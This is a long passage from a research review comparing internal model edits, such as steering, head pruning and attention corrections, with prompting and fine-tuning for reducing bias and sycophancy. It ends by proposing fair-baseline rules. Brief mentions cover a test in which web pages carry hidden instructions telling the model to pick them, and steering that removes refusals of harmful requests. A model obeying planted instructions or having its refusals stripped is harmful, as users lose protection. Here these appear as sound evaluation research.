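Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how steering affects social bias across many features. The researchers picked 29 sparse autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet, most of them related to bias, discrimination, neutrality or politics. They added each feature to the residual stream at strengths from −20 to 20, then tested the model on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, and on two knowledge tests.

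Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 had little effect on the model's knowledge. Accuracy dropped sharply outside this range, and the limits were about the same for all 29 features. Two features were promising within this range. Amplifying "multiple perspectives" to a strength of 5 lowered the overall bias score by only about 3%, but it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on BBQ. Steering with "neutrality and impartiality" reduced bias in all nine categories but slightly lowered accuracy.

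Other features had unexpected effects, given their descriptions. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 22 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 4 points. Anthropic explains that it chose features by the texts that activate them, which may not indicate how the features affect the output.

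The study's main baseline was the unsteered model. *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) also compares steering with prompting, but only for opinions on abortion and immigration. It uses five prompts per topic, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. Claude chose the anti-abortion answer 13% to 83% of the time depending on the prompt, a range of 70 points. Steering the anti-abortion feature moved this figure by 50 points.

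Prompts had side effects too. Changing only the abortion prompt made the share of anti-immigration answers vary between 16% and 51%. Stronger wording didn't always work better, since a prompt that opposed abortion "in all circumstances" produced fewer anti-abortion answers (68%) than a more moderate one (83%). Durmus et al. conclude that neither method is clearly better. They did not test a fairness instruction on BBQ, which would have been the natural comparison for the neutrality features.

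Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, used BBQ as a target rather than a side effect, along with a test of whether models agree with toxic statements about social groups. They applied five steering methods to Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One method was affine concept editing, and another removed a difference-in-means direction throughout the model. For each test, they measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If $y$ is the original accuracy and $y'$ the accuracy after steering,

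$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{y'-y}{1-y}.$$

Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closes, so a method that raises accuracy from 80% to 84% has an effectiveness of 20%. Steering against bias stayed below 20% even where it worked. Removing the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests was much easier, and the two best methods had an effectiveness above 50% in most models. Siu and colleagues suggest that steering may have done little against bias because the models had little left to remove, or because the methods can't make such subtle changes.

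The modest gains came with changes in other behaviours. Steering against bias altered how often Gemma and Qwen made up facts. In Qwen, an edit applied only to selected prompts could reduce stereotyping on BBQ while making the model agree with more toxic statements. Across all steering targets, reasoning declined little, and social behaviours such as sycophancy were among the most affected. An edit that lowers one bias can therefore raise another, which a test of only the targeted bias would miss.

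Siu and colleagues compare the steering methods with one another and with the unsteered model, but not with prompting. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an instruction to avoid stereotypes would close more than a fifth of the gap on BBQ, or whether it would have side effects of its own.

The weak results on BBQ contrast with the success of affine concept editing in hiring. The hiring test only requires equal treatment of paired applicants, whereas BBQ also requires the correct answer, which is sometimes that the text doesn't contain enough information. Equalising the model's internal representations of two groups doesn't by itself make it choose that answer when evidence is missing.

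Findings from clinical tasks are another reason not to expect the hiring results to generalise. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that sparse autoencoders might help detect when a model relies on a patient's race, but were only marginally useful for reducing the bias in realistic tasks.

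## Whether a located head remains the right target in new settings

Researchers find the heads behind a bias using one set of prompts and one version of a model. To be useful, an edit to those heads must also work on other prompts and keep working after the model's next round of training. Several studies have tested this, though only some of them deal with bias.

### Pruning for one kind of advice, testing on another

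Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Bias*, asked Llama 3 8B Instruct questions such as how much to offer for a used car, and changed only the seller's name, for example from Hunter Becker to Jamal Washington. The model suggested lower prices when the name was associated with Black people. They measured the gap as a standardised mean difference,

$$d=\frac{\bar x_{\text{Black}}-\bar x_{\text{white}}}{s},$$

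where $s$ is the pooled standard deviation of the answers. Averaged over ten products, which they had picked from 30 for their large gaps, $d$ was −0.59.

They scored each head by the highest attention from any later token to the name. They then set to zero the 40 heads with the highest scores for Black-associated names, except any that were also in the top five for white-associated names. They also scored single neurons by activation times weight, and pruned those in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated names.

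They then tested each product with three pruned sets of components. The first came from the same prompt. The second contained only components selected for all nine other products. The third contained only components selected for all nine prompts about other matters, such as hours to budget for skiing, the cost of tax preparation or saving for school fees.

| Source of the pruned set | Gap after pruning heads | Gap after pruning neurons |
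|---|---|---|
| No pruning | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same prompt | −0.17 | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.31 | −0.20 |
| Activities, services and finance | −0.57 | −0.37 |

Pruning neurons worked better than pruning heads in every comparison. Pruning heads chosen on the same prompt closed about 70% of the gap, but pruning heads chosen in other contexts closed only 3%. Pruning neurons chosen in other contexts closed 37%. At least 98% of answers stayed within the original range of prices under every method, although this is weak evidence about how pruning affected the model's other abilities.

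Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is only partly a general concept inside the model, and that the law should therefore hold companies partly responsible when they deploy a model for a particular use. The drop across contexts is weaker evidence for this than it looks. A component had to appear in nine lists to enter the second or third set, so these sets were smaller than the first, and the third was smallest. Removing fewer components would probably have less effect even if the bias were the same everywhere. Pruning the same number of components in each condition would separate the two explanations.

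The head scores are also a crude guide to race. Dropping at most five heads from a list of 40 leaves at least 35, and most of these may attend to names of any kind. The scores measure attention rather than effect on the price, so a method that located heads by their causal effect might transfer better.

Internal edits sometimes transfer better than this. Karvonen and Marks's directions also worked on real résumés, although Nguyen and Tan's race subspace failed on a new profile layout.

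### Heads that recur across tasks

The best evidence that located heads can stay relevant comes from research on persuasion, which is closely related to sycophancy. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) gave four models multiple-choice questions with a passage arguing for a particular wrong answer. They patched each head's output from a run without the passage into a run with it. They call the heads that stood out decision heads, and found one in each of three models and two in the fourth.

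They repeated the search on a second task, in which the model picks the best of four web pages and one page contains a hidden instruction to choose it. They also used BBQ, unusually, to study justified changes of answer. Each question came in an ambiguous version, where the right answer is that nobody can tell, and an informative version, which includes evidence that settles it. They patched heads from the informative version into the ambiguous one.

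| Model | Decision heads | Persuasive passage: gain for the original answer | Hidden instruction: gain for the original choice | BBQ: answers changed to the supported one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | 47 points | 32 points | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 | 66 points | 27 points | 47% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 36 points | 21 points | 40% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2 | 80 points | 48 points | 6% and 1% |

The gains are in probability, and the two Qwen heads were patched together except on BBQ. Even on BBQ, the decision heads ranked among the top three of the roughly 770 to 1,150 heads in each model. Gupta and colleagues found that the same heads serve several kinds of misleading hint, which also suggests that a located head can remain the right target in new settings.

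The decision head has the same function across models, but it is in layer 17 in Llama and layer 29 in Gemma. It copies whichever option it attends to. Earlier heads attend to key words in the persuasive passage and alter the vectors at the options, which redirects the decision head's attention. In Llama, restoring only the decision head's original attention pattern recovered 42 of the 47 points.

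This role may explain why these heads transfer better than the ones Ma and colleagues pruned. Every multiple-choice task requires the model to select an option, whatever the subject, but a model asked to suggest a price has no options to copy. Sun and colleagues do not establish whether the same heads matter when a model answers in free text.

Their correction changes where the decision heads attend. Each head computes a key $W_K h$ from a token's vector $h$, and they add a small trained term:

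$$k=W_Kh+B\,(A^{\top}h).$$

The matrix $A$ extracts two numbers from the vector, and $B$ turns them into an adjustment to the key. On new questions, this correction raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 points and left about 95% of the answers to unpersuasive prompts unchanged. When trained on two of three kinds of appeal (logic, credibility and emotion) and tested on the third, it raised accuracy by 8.5 to 45 points. In eight of the twelve tests, this gain was within four points of the gain on the kinds used in training.

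Retraining the correction for the web pages reduced how often the models chose the page with the hidden instruction by 29 to 47 points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when there was no hidden instruction. So the location carried over to the new task, but the correction had to be retrained and did more damage there.

The edit succeeded on BBQ, but stopping the heads from attending to the user's argument could also make the model ignore sound arguments, if the same heads carry good evidence into the answer. The 95% figure can't rule this out because it covers only prompts without an appeal.

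### Four tests of a head's role

A head that matters on several tasks may still do something other than what its label suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, separates four kinds of evidence that researchers often treat as one:

1. A head is *necessary* if setting its output to zero damages the task in question more than it damages others.
2. Task information is *decodable* if a simple classifier can read from the head's output which computation the prompt requests.
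3. The damage is *reversible* if restoring the head's own output on the same prompt repairs it.
4. The role is *transferable* if copying the output from one prompt into another makes the model carry out the first prompt's computation.

The heads came from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the tasks were arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke lists eight heads or groups of heads that passed the first three tests with repairs made while the model reads the prompt, but all eight failed the fourth. In five cases, the copied output did almost nothing or worked against the expected answer. In the other three, it had an effect, but so did the controls.

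One of those three is a head in Qwen's first layer that helps with clock times. Restoring its output repaired 82% of the damage from removing it. Copying its output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but copying it from another subtraction prompt raised that log-probability by 1.34. The head was therefore carrying general content from the prompt. Without this control, a researcher could have reported it as an addition head.

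Quirke acknowledges a weakness in the test. A vector known to encode a task raised success on a comparison task from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The heads were tested under this harder condition, so their failure could partly reflect the difficulty of overriding an explicit request.

None of the tasks concerns bias, and a bias correction doesn't need to pass the fourth test. If removing a head reduces stereotyping on every new prompt, the removal is useful regardless of what the head does. The test matters when a developer relies on the head's label instead of new measurements, for example by assuming that a "gender head" found using career questions is also the right one to remove for medical advice.

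### After a change of wording or more training

In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for the connections between components that matter most for gender and nationality bias in two GPT-2 models and Llama 2. They compared prompts such as "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so". The important connections changed with the wording, although the kind of bias was the same, and also changed after fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on unrelated text that left the bias unchanged.

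In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for a different bias. The four models they tested continued sentences about "us" more positively than matched sentences about "them". The set of connections important to this bias changed after training meant to remove it, and also after training on Shakespeare. Patching these connections reduced the bias more than patching random ones, but it substantially damaged the models' performance on grammar, common-sense and text-prediction tests. Chandna and colleagues found similar damage to grammar judgements and the recognition of names.

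Both studies compare lists of top-ranked connections, but a change in the list doesn't show that the edit would fail. The rankings are based on a derivative, and small changes in the scores can move a connection on or off the list. A more direct test would be to apply the old edit to the newly trained model and measure the bias again.

In a related test of fine-tuning located components, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Navigating by Old Maps*) trained Mistral 7B on a target task while trying to preserve its performance on a science quiz. They compared updating all the weights, only 800 weight matrices located before training, and only 800 random matrices. On arithmetic, training the located matrices worked better than training everything, but no better than training the random ones. When they varied the number of matrices from 500 to 4,000, accuracy was 71% to 76% with located matrices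 and 72% to 75% with random ones, so the benefit apparently came from training fewer weights.

They attribute this to locating the components before training. Training shifts the task to other components, and freezing everything outside the original location blocks that shift. To check, they trained the whole model, located the important components afterwards, then returned to the original model and trained only those components. This clearly improved accuracy. The method doesn't save any training, since it requires the full run first, but it suggests that good locations exist and that examining the original model doesn't identify them.

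Chen and colleagues also argue that attention moves more during training than the feed-forward blocks do, which would make located heads go stale especially fast. Their measure of movement is

$$\mathrm{CD}=\sum_{e}\left|I_e(\theta)-I_e(\theta')\right|,$$

where $I_e$ is the effect of connection $e$ on the output, before and after training. This can be large even if the most important connections remain the same, because it also counts changes in their strength. And in the task closest to gender bias, predicting "he" or "she" from a name, attention moved slightly less than the feed-forward blocks (0.89 against 0.95, in units of $10^{-5}$).

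They add that locating components does help when the target is factual knowledge. When they made the model forget hazardous biology, training located components beat training random ones by only two points (73.6% against 71.6%). For a copying skill that depends mostly on attention, the lead was 0.3 points. The contrast fits their theory but is too small to be strong evidence for it.

This evidence concerns which weights to train, as in the pinpoint tuning of sycophancy heads, so it doesn't show that an edit applied while the model runs will stop working after an update. But it does give a developer good reason to repeat the search for the heads, or at least the tests, after every round of training.

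### Whether location shows where to edit

Doubts about using location to choose where to edit a model predate most of the work on bias. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the location of a fact barely predicted where best to edit it. They then looked for a closer link by changing the goal of the edit to erasing facts, strengthening them or restoring them from a disturbed prompt. Across these goals and four editing methods, the location results explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation in editing success.

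One reason may be that the edits worked at nearly every layer. ROME's average success score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so location had little variation to explain. They suggest that many layers could store a fact and that an edit in one can override what the others contribute. They conclude that finding where information travels in the normal run is a different question from finding where a change has the desired effect.

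Later work on bias only partly agrees. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2023 study that traced gender bias to particular heads in late layers and reduced it by fine-tuning only those heads. They also report that racial information in medical tasks is more scattered than gender information, across early and middle feed-forward layers, so a head edit that works for gender may have no good equivalent for race. Prama and colleagues also found that located components did better than random ones. But that is an easier standard to meet than the one from 2023, which requires a stronger location result to predict a better edit.

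Studies disagree most about trained edits. Wang and Veitch found that, once trained, steering vectors worked about as well for truthfulness on random heads as on located ones. When Sun and colleagues trained their correction on random heads in the same layers, it had almost no effect. The type of edit probably explains the difference. A vector added to a head's output reaches the residual stream whatever the head normally does, so almost any head can be used. A change to a head's keys only redirects its attention, which helps only if that head already helps determine the model's choice. Location therefore matters more for edits that depend on what the head already does.

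### Prompts have to pass the same test

Instructions also fail in new settings. In the hiring experiments, anti-bias instructions failed once the prompt described a real company. In the persuasion experiments, Sun and colleagues used a system message to tell the models that "the user's arguments and confidence must not determine your answer", but the persuasive passages still changed between 34% and 63% of the initially correct answers. They did not run the test without this message, so it may have helped somewhat.

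A failed prompt is easier to repair than a failed head edit. A developer can reword a sentence and test it on the next model the same day. A head's number in one model doesn't identify the equivalent head in another, so the developer has to search again. Both corrections need to be measured again in each new setting, since neither has a track record that would justify skipping this.

Locating a cause can help researchers choose those measurements. Since the earlier heads in the persuasion circuit read key words such as the name of the wrong answer, Sun and colleagues asked whether persuasion depends on the name. They replaced it with a description, changing "Herodotus" to "the Father of History", and left the rest of the passage unchanged.

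| Model | Answers changed by the original passage | Answers changed without the name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 21% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63% | 39% |
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 27% |

A passage is more persuasive when it names the answer, but the models were often swayed by passages that didn't. A tester could have thought of leaving out the answer without looking inside a model, though the circuit was a specific reason to try it. The result is also useful for black-box corrections, because a filter that deletes sentences naming one of the options would miss many of these passages.

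## How often the published studies leave out strong baselines

Most studies of internal edits don't compare the edit with a prompt or with fine-tuning, and those that use a prompt rarely try to find a good one. The best available count covers internal edits for all purposes. In a smaller count of eleven studies on bias, six compared the edit with a prompt, but none tuned the prompt or compared the edit with fine-tuning.

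### A review of more than 130 papers

Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed methods that find how a model represents a concept and use that to change its activations or weights. These methods include most kinds of steering but not activation patching. The reviewers started from three early papers, followed citations in both directions and also searched by keyword. Their search was systematic for papers published up to August 2024 and partial after that.

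For each paper, they recorded whether it compared the edit with a different kind of method and which of the two controlled the model's behaviour better. If a paper tested several prompts, they used the best one, and if it covered several tasks, they averaged the results.

| Rival to the internal edit | Papers with a comparison | Edit better | Equal | Rival better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 24 | 18 | 0 | 7 |
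| Fine-tuning | 25 | 18 | 3 | 5 |
| Adjusting token probabilities during generation | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

Fewer than one in five of the papers compared the edit with prompting, and about the same share compared it with fine-tuning. The figures are slightly uncertain because the outcomes in the first two rows add up to one more than the number of papers Wehner and colleagues give in the text, but this doesn't affect the main finding. Some of the 130 papers had no practical aim, so counting them makes the shares look lower than they should. But even if all 24 prompting comparisons came from the 87 papers in the review's publication statistics, the share for prompting would be only 28%.

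Side effects received even less attention. Only seven of the comparisons with prompting and eleven of those with fine-tuning also show which method did less damage to the model's general abilities. Overall, 35% of the papers reported any change in those abilities.

Wehner and colleagues conclude that internal edits tend to control behaviour better than prompting, since they won in 75% of the comparisons. They also warn that most of these comparisons come from papers that propose an edit, which biases the results in its favour. A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the edit wins in a share $w$ of all the comparisons that researchers run, and that they publish every win but only a fraction $r$ of the other results. The share of wins in the published literature is then

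$$\frac{w}{w+r(1-w)}.$$

If the edit and the prompt each win half the time, and researchers publish all of the edit's wins but only a third of its losses, the edit wins 75% of published comparisons. Nobody knows the true fraction of losses that gets published, $r$, but the observed win rate is compatible with the edit having no advantage.

The list of papers behind the count also omits Li and colleagues' original truthfulness experiment from the prompting comparisons. Worked examples in the prompt beat head steering in that experiment, a result the review mentions elsewhere. In the fine-tuning row, the review counts trained edits such as ReFT, the family that includes LoReFT, as internal edits, so some of the 18 wins over fine-tuning are wins for one kind of training over another.

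The review's success rates for particular concepts need similar caution. Experiments succeeded in all 11 cases on fairness and in 83 of 85 on the seven most common concepts combined. "Success" here means a significant improvement over the unedited model, so an edit could succeed every time and still do worse than a one-sentence instruction. Wehner and colleagues add that researchers who set out to evaluate a method neutrally often find concepts it can't control, whereas papers that introduce a method rarely report any. Only 3 of the 87 papers in their publication statistics had evaluation as their main aim.

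### What two surveys from 2026 record

Zhang and colleagues list more than 200 papers in their survey of practical interpretability, including 15 on fairness and bias, six of which are about attention. For each paper, they record which part of the model it studies, how it locates the relevant components and how it changes them, but not which baselines it uses. The list therefore doesn't show whether any of the six attention papers tested a prompt.

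The survey also proposes a minimal standard for evaluating edits in mathematical reasoning, safety and factual knowledge, but not bias. The standard requires a check for side effects in each area. The survey suggests comparing ways of changing the same located features: scaling them, adding a steering vector or updating the weights around them. This would show which internal edit works best, but not whether an internal edit is needed.

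In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders and identified the choice of baseline as one reason the studies disagree about the method's usefulness. In one study, classifiers built on autoencoder features did well against classifiers that used the model's ordinary activations at the last token. Another study added a baseline that combined information from the ordinary activations at all tokens, and the autoencoder's advantage shrank. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also differ in other ways.

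The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. In an experiment on sentiment in Gemma-2-2B, F1, a measure of classification quality, rose by 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another. It isn't clear whether the second template left less room for improvement or interfered with the method, but either way, a result from a single template is weak evidence of the method's general value.

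Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing methods with matched labels and equal tuning budgets. For controlling a model's output, they suggest comparing against steering in the ordinary activation space, which is another internal edit. In one benchmark of steering a model towards a chosen language, that simpler edit scored 84.5 and the autoencoder version scored 42.3. A strong baseline of this kind can be enough to show that a more complicated method isn't worth using, but it doesn't show that the simpler edit works better than telling the model to answer in that language.

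### Eleven studies of bias

The next table covers eleven studies that test an internal edit as a fix for social, label, position or judging bias, or for sycophancy. It counts the competing methods in each study's main comparisons and may miss any that appear only in supplementary tests. "Other internal edits" means methods with a different design or from other researchers, not variants of the proposed edit.

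| Study | Random control | Other internal edits | Number of prompts | Calibration or rewriting | Fine-tuning | Edit and prompt together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Zayed and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | – | – | – | Calibration | – | – |
| Adila and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Dasu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – |
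| Adiga and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 1 | – | – | Yes |
| Nguyen and Tan | Yes | – | 6 | – | – | – |
| Karvonen and Marks | – | – | 4 | – | – | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | Yes | – | 1 | – | – | Yes |
| Genadi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | 1 | – | – | – |
| He and colleagues | – | Yes | 2 | Rewriting | – | – |
| **Studies out of 11** | **7** | **6** | **6** | **2** | **0** | **3** |

Seven of the eleven studies include at least one black-box baseline, a much higher share than in the larger review. Publication date probably explains part of the difference. None of the four studies from 2023 and 2024 used a prompt as a baseline, while six of the seven from 2025 and 2026 did. The later studies also mostly use chat models, for which an instruction is a more obvious baseline.

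A black-box baseline is a serious test only if the researchers tried to make it work. A reasonable minimum is to tune it, or choose it from several candidates, using data separate from the test questions. No prompt in the table meets this standard. Four of the six studies used only one or two fixed wordings. In the other two, the researchers tried more wordings but didn't use separate data to choose one.

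The prototypical calibration in Zhou and colleagues' study is the only black-box baseline in the table that counts as strong, because fitting its clusters to example data amounts to tuning. It counts despite performing poorly on average, since a strong baseline in this sense only has to have had a fair chance.

In all six studies with a prompt, the researchers used data to choose the heads, directions or strength of the edit. The edit outperformed the prompt in every study except those by Han and colleagues and by He and colleagues, although Genadi and colleagues' result may be due to chance. Tuning the prompts as well might have changed some of these outcomes, though in the hiring experiments the best instruction for one company was no better than average for another.

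No study in the table compares its edit with fine-tuning. This is the most striking gap in the count, since lack of access to the weights rarely prevents such a comparison. The pinpoint tuning study did compare its method with ordinary fine-tuning, but it isn't in the table because pinpoint tuning is itself a form of fine-tuning.

The models are also small. In the seven studies with a black-box rival, the largest models compared had 3, 4, 6, 8, 13, 27 and 27 billion parameters. Wehner and colleagues found that most experiments more generally used models of 3 to 10 billion. They cite four papers that compared sizes within a model family, and none found a clear relationship between size and how well steering works. In AxBench, however, prompting did much better in the larger of the two models. If both findings hold more widely, testing on small models makes internal edits compare better with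 prompting than they would in the larger models most people use.

The eleven studies lean towards work that is useful for comparing corrections, so the share of all bias papers that include a prompt baseline is probably lower than six in eleven. Because the sample is limited to published papers, it also excludes any projects that researchers abandoned when a prompt worked just as well. The count treats all baselines in a column alike, although some are much weaker tests than others.

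### Why the baselines are missing

Some studies had good reason to leave out prompting, because BERT can't follow an instruction at all, and GPT-2 and GPT-J do so poorly. Of the 229 experiments that Wehner and colleagues counted up to August 2024, 164 used base models, which hadn't been trained on human preferences, and the other 65 used preference-tuned ones. Prompting would often have been a weak baseline in these base models, so we can infer little about the researchers' standards from its absence. But fine-tuning and calibration work in older models too, so the same reason doesn't justify leaving them out.

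Other researchers were looking for a cause of bias. Yang and colleagues' main question was "how does bias manifest and behave internally in a language model?", and they put the masking experiment in an appendix as an initial exploration. A random control is the right comparison for that question. But researchers with that aim often make practical claims too. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier corrections for their high training cost, poor generalisation and damage to the model's language ability, then call their own masking result encouraging. A reader could easily conclude that masking is better than those corrections, but the experiments don't test that.

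Habits within the field also help explain why strong baselines are missing. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that interpretability papers can be accepted for a new method alone, without showing that it is useful, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". In mainstream machine learning, they note, a new method has to show gains on established benchmarks. Without a shared benchmark, interpretability researchers tend to compare their method with other interpretability methods, because those are the ones they know. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability actionable, 21.8% of submissions were marked as not actionable enough by at least one reviewer.

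Even sensible advice can reinforce the habit of leaving out strong baselines. Wehner and colleagues ask authors to compare a new edit with the current best method, because many papers compare only with early edits that others have since surpassed. A researcher with limited time may follow this advice by adding three newer internal edits as baselines but no prompt.

Studies also leave out baselines because of the effort involved, which is sometimes a weak reason, as when Adila and colleagues left out calibration. Fine-tuning takes more work, since it requires training data and a choice of settings, and a badly trained baseline is of little use for comparison. Effort hardly justifies leaving out an instruction, however, because writing ten versions and testing them on a few hundred questions takes much less work than searching a thousand attention heads.

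### The argument for a practical rival

Orgad and colleagues argue most directly for changing this practice. They describe comparing interpretability methods only with one another as "grading on a curve", because the best of several weak methods can still look good. They propose measuring how much a method adds to simpler ones that need no understanding of the model's internals. For example, researchers who steer a model towards refusing harmful requests should also try a targeted prompt and a small LoRA adapter. They also expect practitioners to adopt interpretability methods only if there is clear evidence that these methods outperform the alternatives with little extra effort, and they say this evidence is still missing in many areas.

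A similar gap exists in auditing, where researchers use interpretability tools to find out what a model is doing rather than to correct it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) points out that many evaluations don't check whether asking the model would have revealed the same thing. It tests this with 720 models trained to make decisions by a hidden rule. Some explain their rule correctly, some give no explanation and some confidently describe a different rule. An auditor then has to predict new decisions from ten examples, with or without the output of an interpretability tool. A tool that helps only when the model would have explained itself anyway adds nothing. The equivalent mistake in bias research is to credit an edit with an improvement that a simple prompt would also have produced.

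The main objection is that interpretability is a basic science and shouldn't have to justify itself by immediate use. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, defends curiosity-driven work by arguing that nobody can yet know which techniques will be useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this and don't ask every paper to produce a practical result. The objection is a good defence of studies that only claim to have found the heads behind a bias, but not of papers that recommend removing those heads, because an engineer who follows that recommendation gives up the chance to use another method.

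Practice has started to change since AxBench made prompting a standard baseline in early 2025. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes a prompt baseline, following the advice of one of AxBench's developers. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models and agents, has eight baselines: the unmodified model, a prompt and six internal edits, including the head steering of Li and colleagues. These baselines are stronger than those in most of the bias studies, but the prompt is just the target behaviour written as an instruction, and fine-tuning is again missing.

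## What a fair comparison requires

Comparing an edit with a prompt or a fine-tuned model is fair only if researchers put as much effort into developing the alternative as the edit. If they tune the edit on hundreds of questions but write a single untested prompt, the result mostly reflects the difference in effort.

Published advice covers part of what a fair comparison requires. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) recommend testing on free text that resembles the intended use, considering the model's probabilities as well as its words, using a measure that works across behaviours, and including an informative baseline. Their baseline is the unedited model, so a study could meet all these conditions without testing a prompt. In *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, Braun and colleagues (2024) recommend using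 shared benchmarks and realistic tasks and reporting any lost abilities. They also ask when steering is preferable to fine-tuning, but do not answer the question. The following protocol combines this advice with newer proposals.

| Rule | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Give every method the same labelled examples and number of trials | One method wins because it had more tuning |
| Choose settings on development questions and test them on new ones | A lucky setting looks like a good one |
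| Try deleting, masking or reordering the irrelevant cue first | The edit gets credit for something a text filter can do |
| Choose the best of several prompts and report the spread | One poor wording passes for a limit of prompting |
| Calibrate wherever output probabilities are available | The edit gets credit for removing a constant preference |
| Train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) on the same examples | A benefit of training passes for a benefit of location |
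| Edit random heads or directions, matched in layer and size | General disturbance passes for a targeted effect |
| Test the edit and the best rival together | Two corrections that complement each other look like alternatives |
| Compare remaining bias at equal accuracy, over a range of strengths | A strong setting of one method meets a weak setting of another |
| Include cases where the cue is informative | Over-correction passes for success |
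| Test settings unlike those used for tuning | A correction that fits one prompt format looks general |
| Count labels, extra calls, delay and access to weights | Hidden costs make a correction look cheap |

### Equal data and equal tuning

The researcher first divides the labelled questions into three parts: one for fitting every method, one for choosing each method's settings (the development questions), and one that stays untouched until all settings are final.

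A trial scores one setting on the development questions. The setting could be a prompt wording, a learning rate, or a number of heads combined with a strength. Extra trials can matter as much as the choice of method. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), tuning a steering method separately for each concept rather than using shared settings raised its AxBench score by 0.14 to 0.19, which is more than the 0.13 gap between LoReFT and LoRA in the original AxBench results.

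Trying more settings also inflates the best score by chance. Suppose fifty settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the researcher scores each one on a separate sample of 200 questions. The best score will be about 77%. The effect is smaller when all settings share the same questions, but only scoring the chosen setting on new questions removes it, which is why AxBench chooses steering strengths on separate instructions from those it uses for the final evaluation.

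A comparison can match methods in size without giving them the same data. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) matches steering and fine-tuning adapters in rank and applies both at every token, but steering also gets a second dataset for finding its directions. That dataset has labels rather than example replies for a model to imitate, which is a reason not to use it for fine-tuning, but a user of steering would still have to collect it.

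The amount of data can also change the ranking. Yang and colleagues found in their benchmark of side effects that difference-in-means kept much of its full effect with a few examples, while LoRA needed more. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) reports that LoRA's damage to other abilities grew with the size of the training set. Repeating the main comparison with, say, a quarter of the examples would show whether the best method depends on the amount of data.

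For prompting, each wording counts as a trial. The researcher should report the best, median and worst results on the test questions, and identify the wording that did best on the development questions. If the results vary widely, users also need development questions to find a good prompt. These questions should cover varied situations, because in the hiring experiments the best instruction for one company was no better than average for another.

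### Rivals that use the same information

Deletion should use the same information about the cue as the edit. If the edit relies on a program to find a user's remark, the researcher can delete whatever that program marks. If the edit works without finding the remark, deletion needs its own detector, and the comparison should count the detector's mistakes and running time against deletion. Masking, which hides the marked tokens from attention but leaves them in the prompt, may do less damage when the detector is wrong. For position bias, the equivalent first baseline is reordering the options.

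Researchers can also adapt calibration to the cue. If the cue is a user suggesting option B, they can add that suggestion to a content-free question and divide the model's probabilities on the real question by its probabilities on the content-free one. Averaging the probabilities over development questions with the same suggestion may give a better estimate of the bias than a content-free question does. Calibrating this way takes little compute and removes any shift towards B that is the same for every question.

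A fair comparison should also tune LoRA's learning rate and length of training, since its AxBench score rose with more careful training. The training examples should include cases that the correction must not change, such as questions where the user is right.

To test two corrections together, the researcher runs the model with neither, with each alone and with both. If an edit is combined with a prompt, the edit's strength needs tuning again with the prompt in place, because the prompt changes the activations that the edit acts on. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a similar problem within steering. It compares methods that intervene only at some tokens, all set to intervene at the same rate. That rate has to be set with steering on, because each intervention changes how often later ones occur.

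### Random controls of equal size

Random heads should come from the same layers as the located heads, in the same number, and receive the same tuning. Without the same tuning, the random heads may perform worse only because nobody optimised them. In Wang and Veitch's experiments, for example, random heads did worse at first but matched the located ones once steering vectors were trained for both.

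Random directions are harder to match, because two vectors of the same length can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match the disturbance itself. They run the model on unrelated prompts with and without the edit and measure

$$\kappa=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_{\text{edit}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

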